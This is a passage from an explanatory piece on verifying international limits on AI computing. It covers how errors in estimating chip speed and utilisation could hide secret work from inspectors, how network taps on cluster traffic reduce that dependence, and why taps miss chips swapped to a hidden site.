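where utilisation is the share of the peak that the program achieves. If the chips are really 20 per cent faster than the inspector believes, the declared work takes only 83 per cent of the time, and the state can use the rest for secret work.

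Errors in utilisation matter just as much. If the inspector assumes 40 per cent and the state achieves 50, a fifth of the chips' time is free for secret work. An honest state that achieves only 40 per cent when the inspector assumes 50 will have a fifth of its chips' time look suspicious. Baker and colleagues would establish the peak speed from reference chips or by delayering, which would require the laboratory that Cankaya hoped to avoid.

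The taps make the inspector less dependent on that estimate. If declared work explains all the traffic, extra speed inside the building is of limited use to the state, even if the inspector has the peak wrong. Accounting is then a backup check, and a rough estimate of the peak may be enough.

Network taps do not help against a swap that moves genuine chips elsewhere. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) place undeclared computing resources outside the scope of their taps, which register only traffic that passes through them. A thousand H100s at a hidden site would send nothing through the monitored cables. To discover the swap, inspectors would have to find the replicas left in the declared hall or notice that the hall does less computation than its declared chips should.
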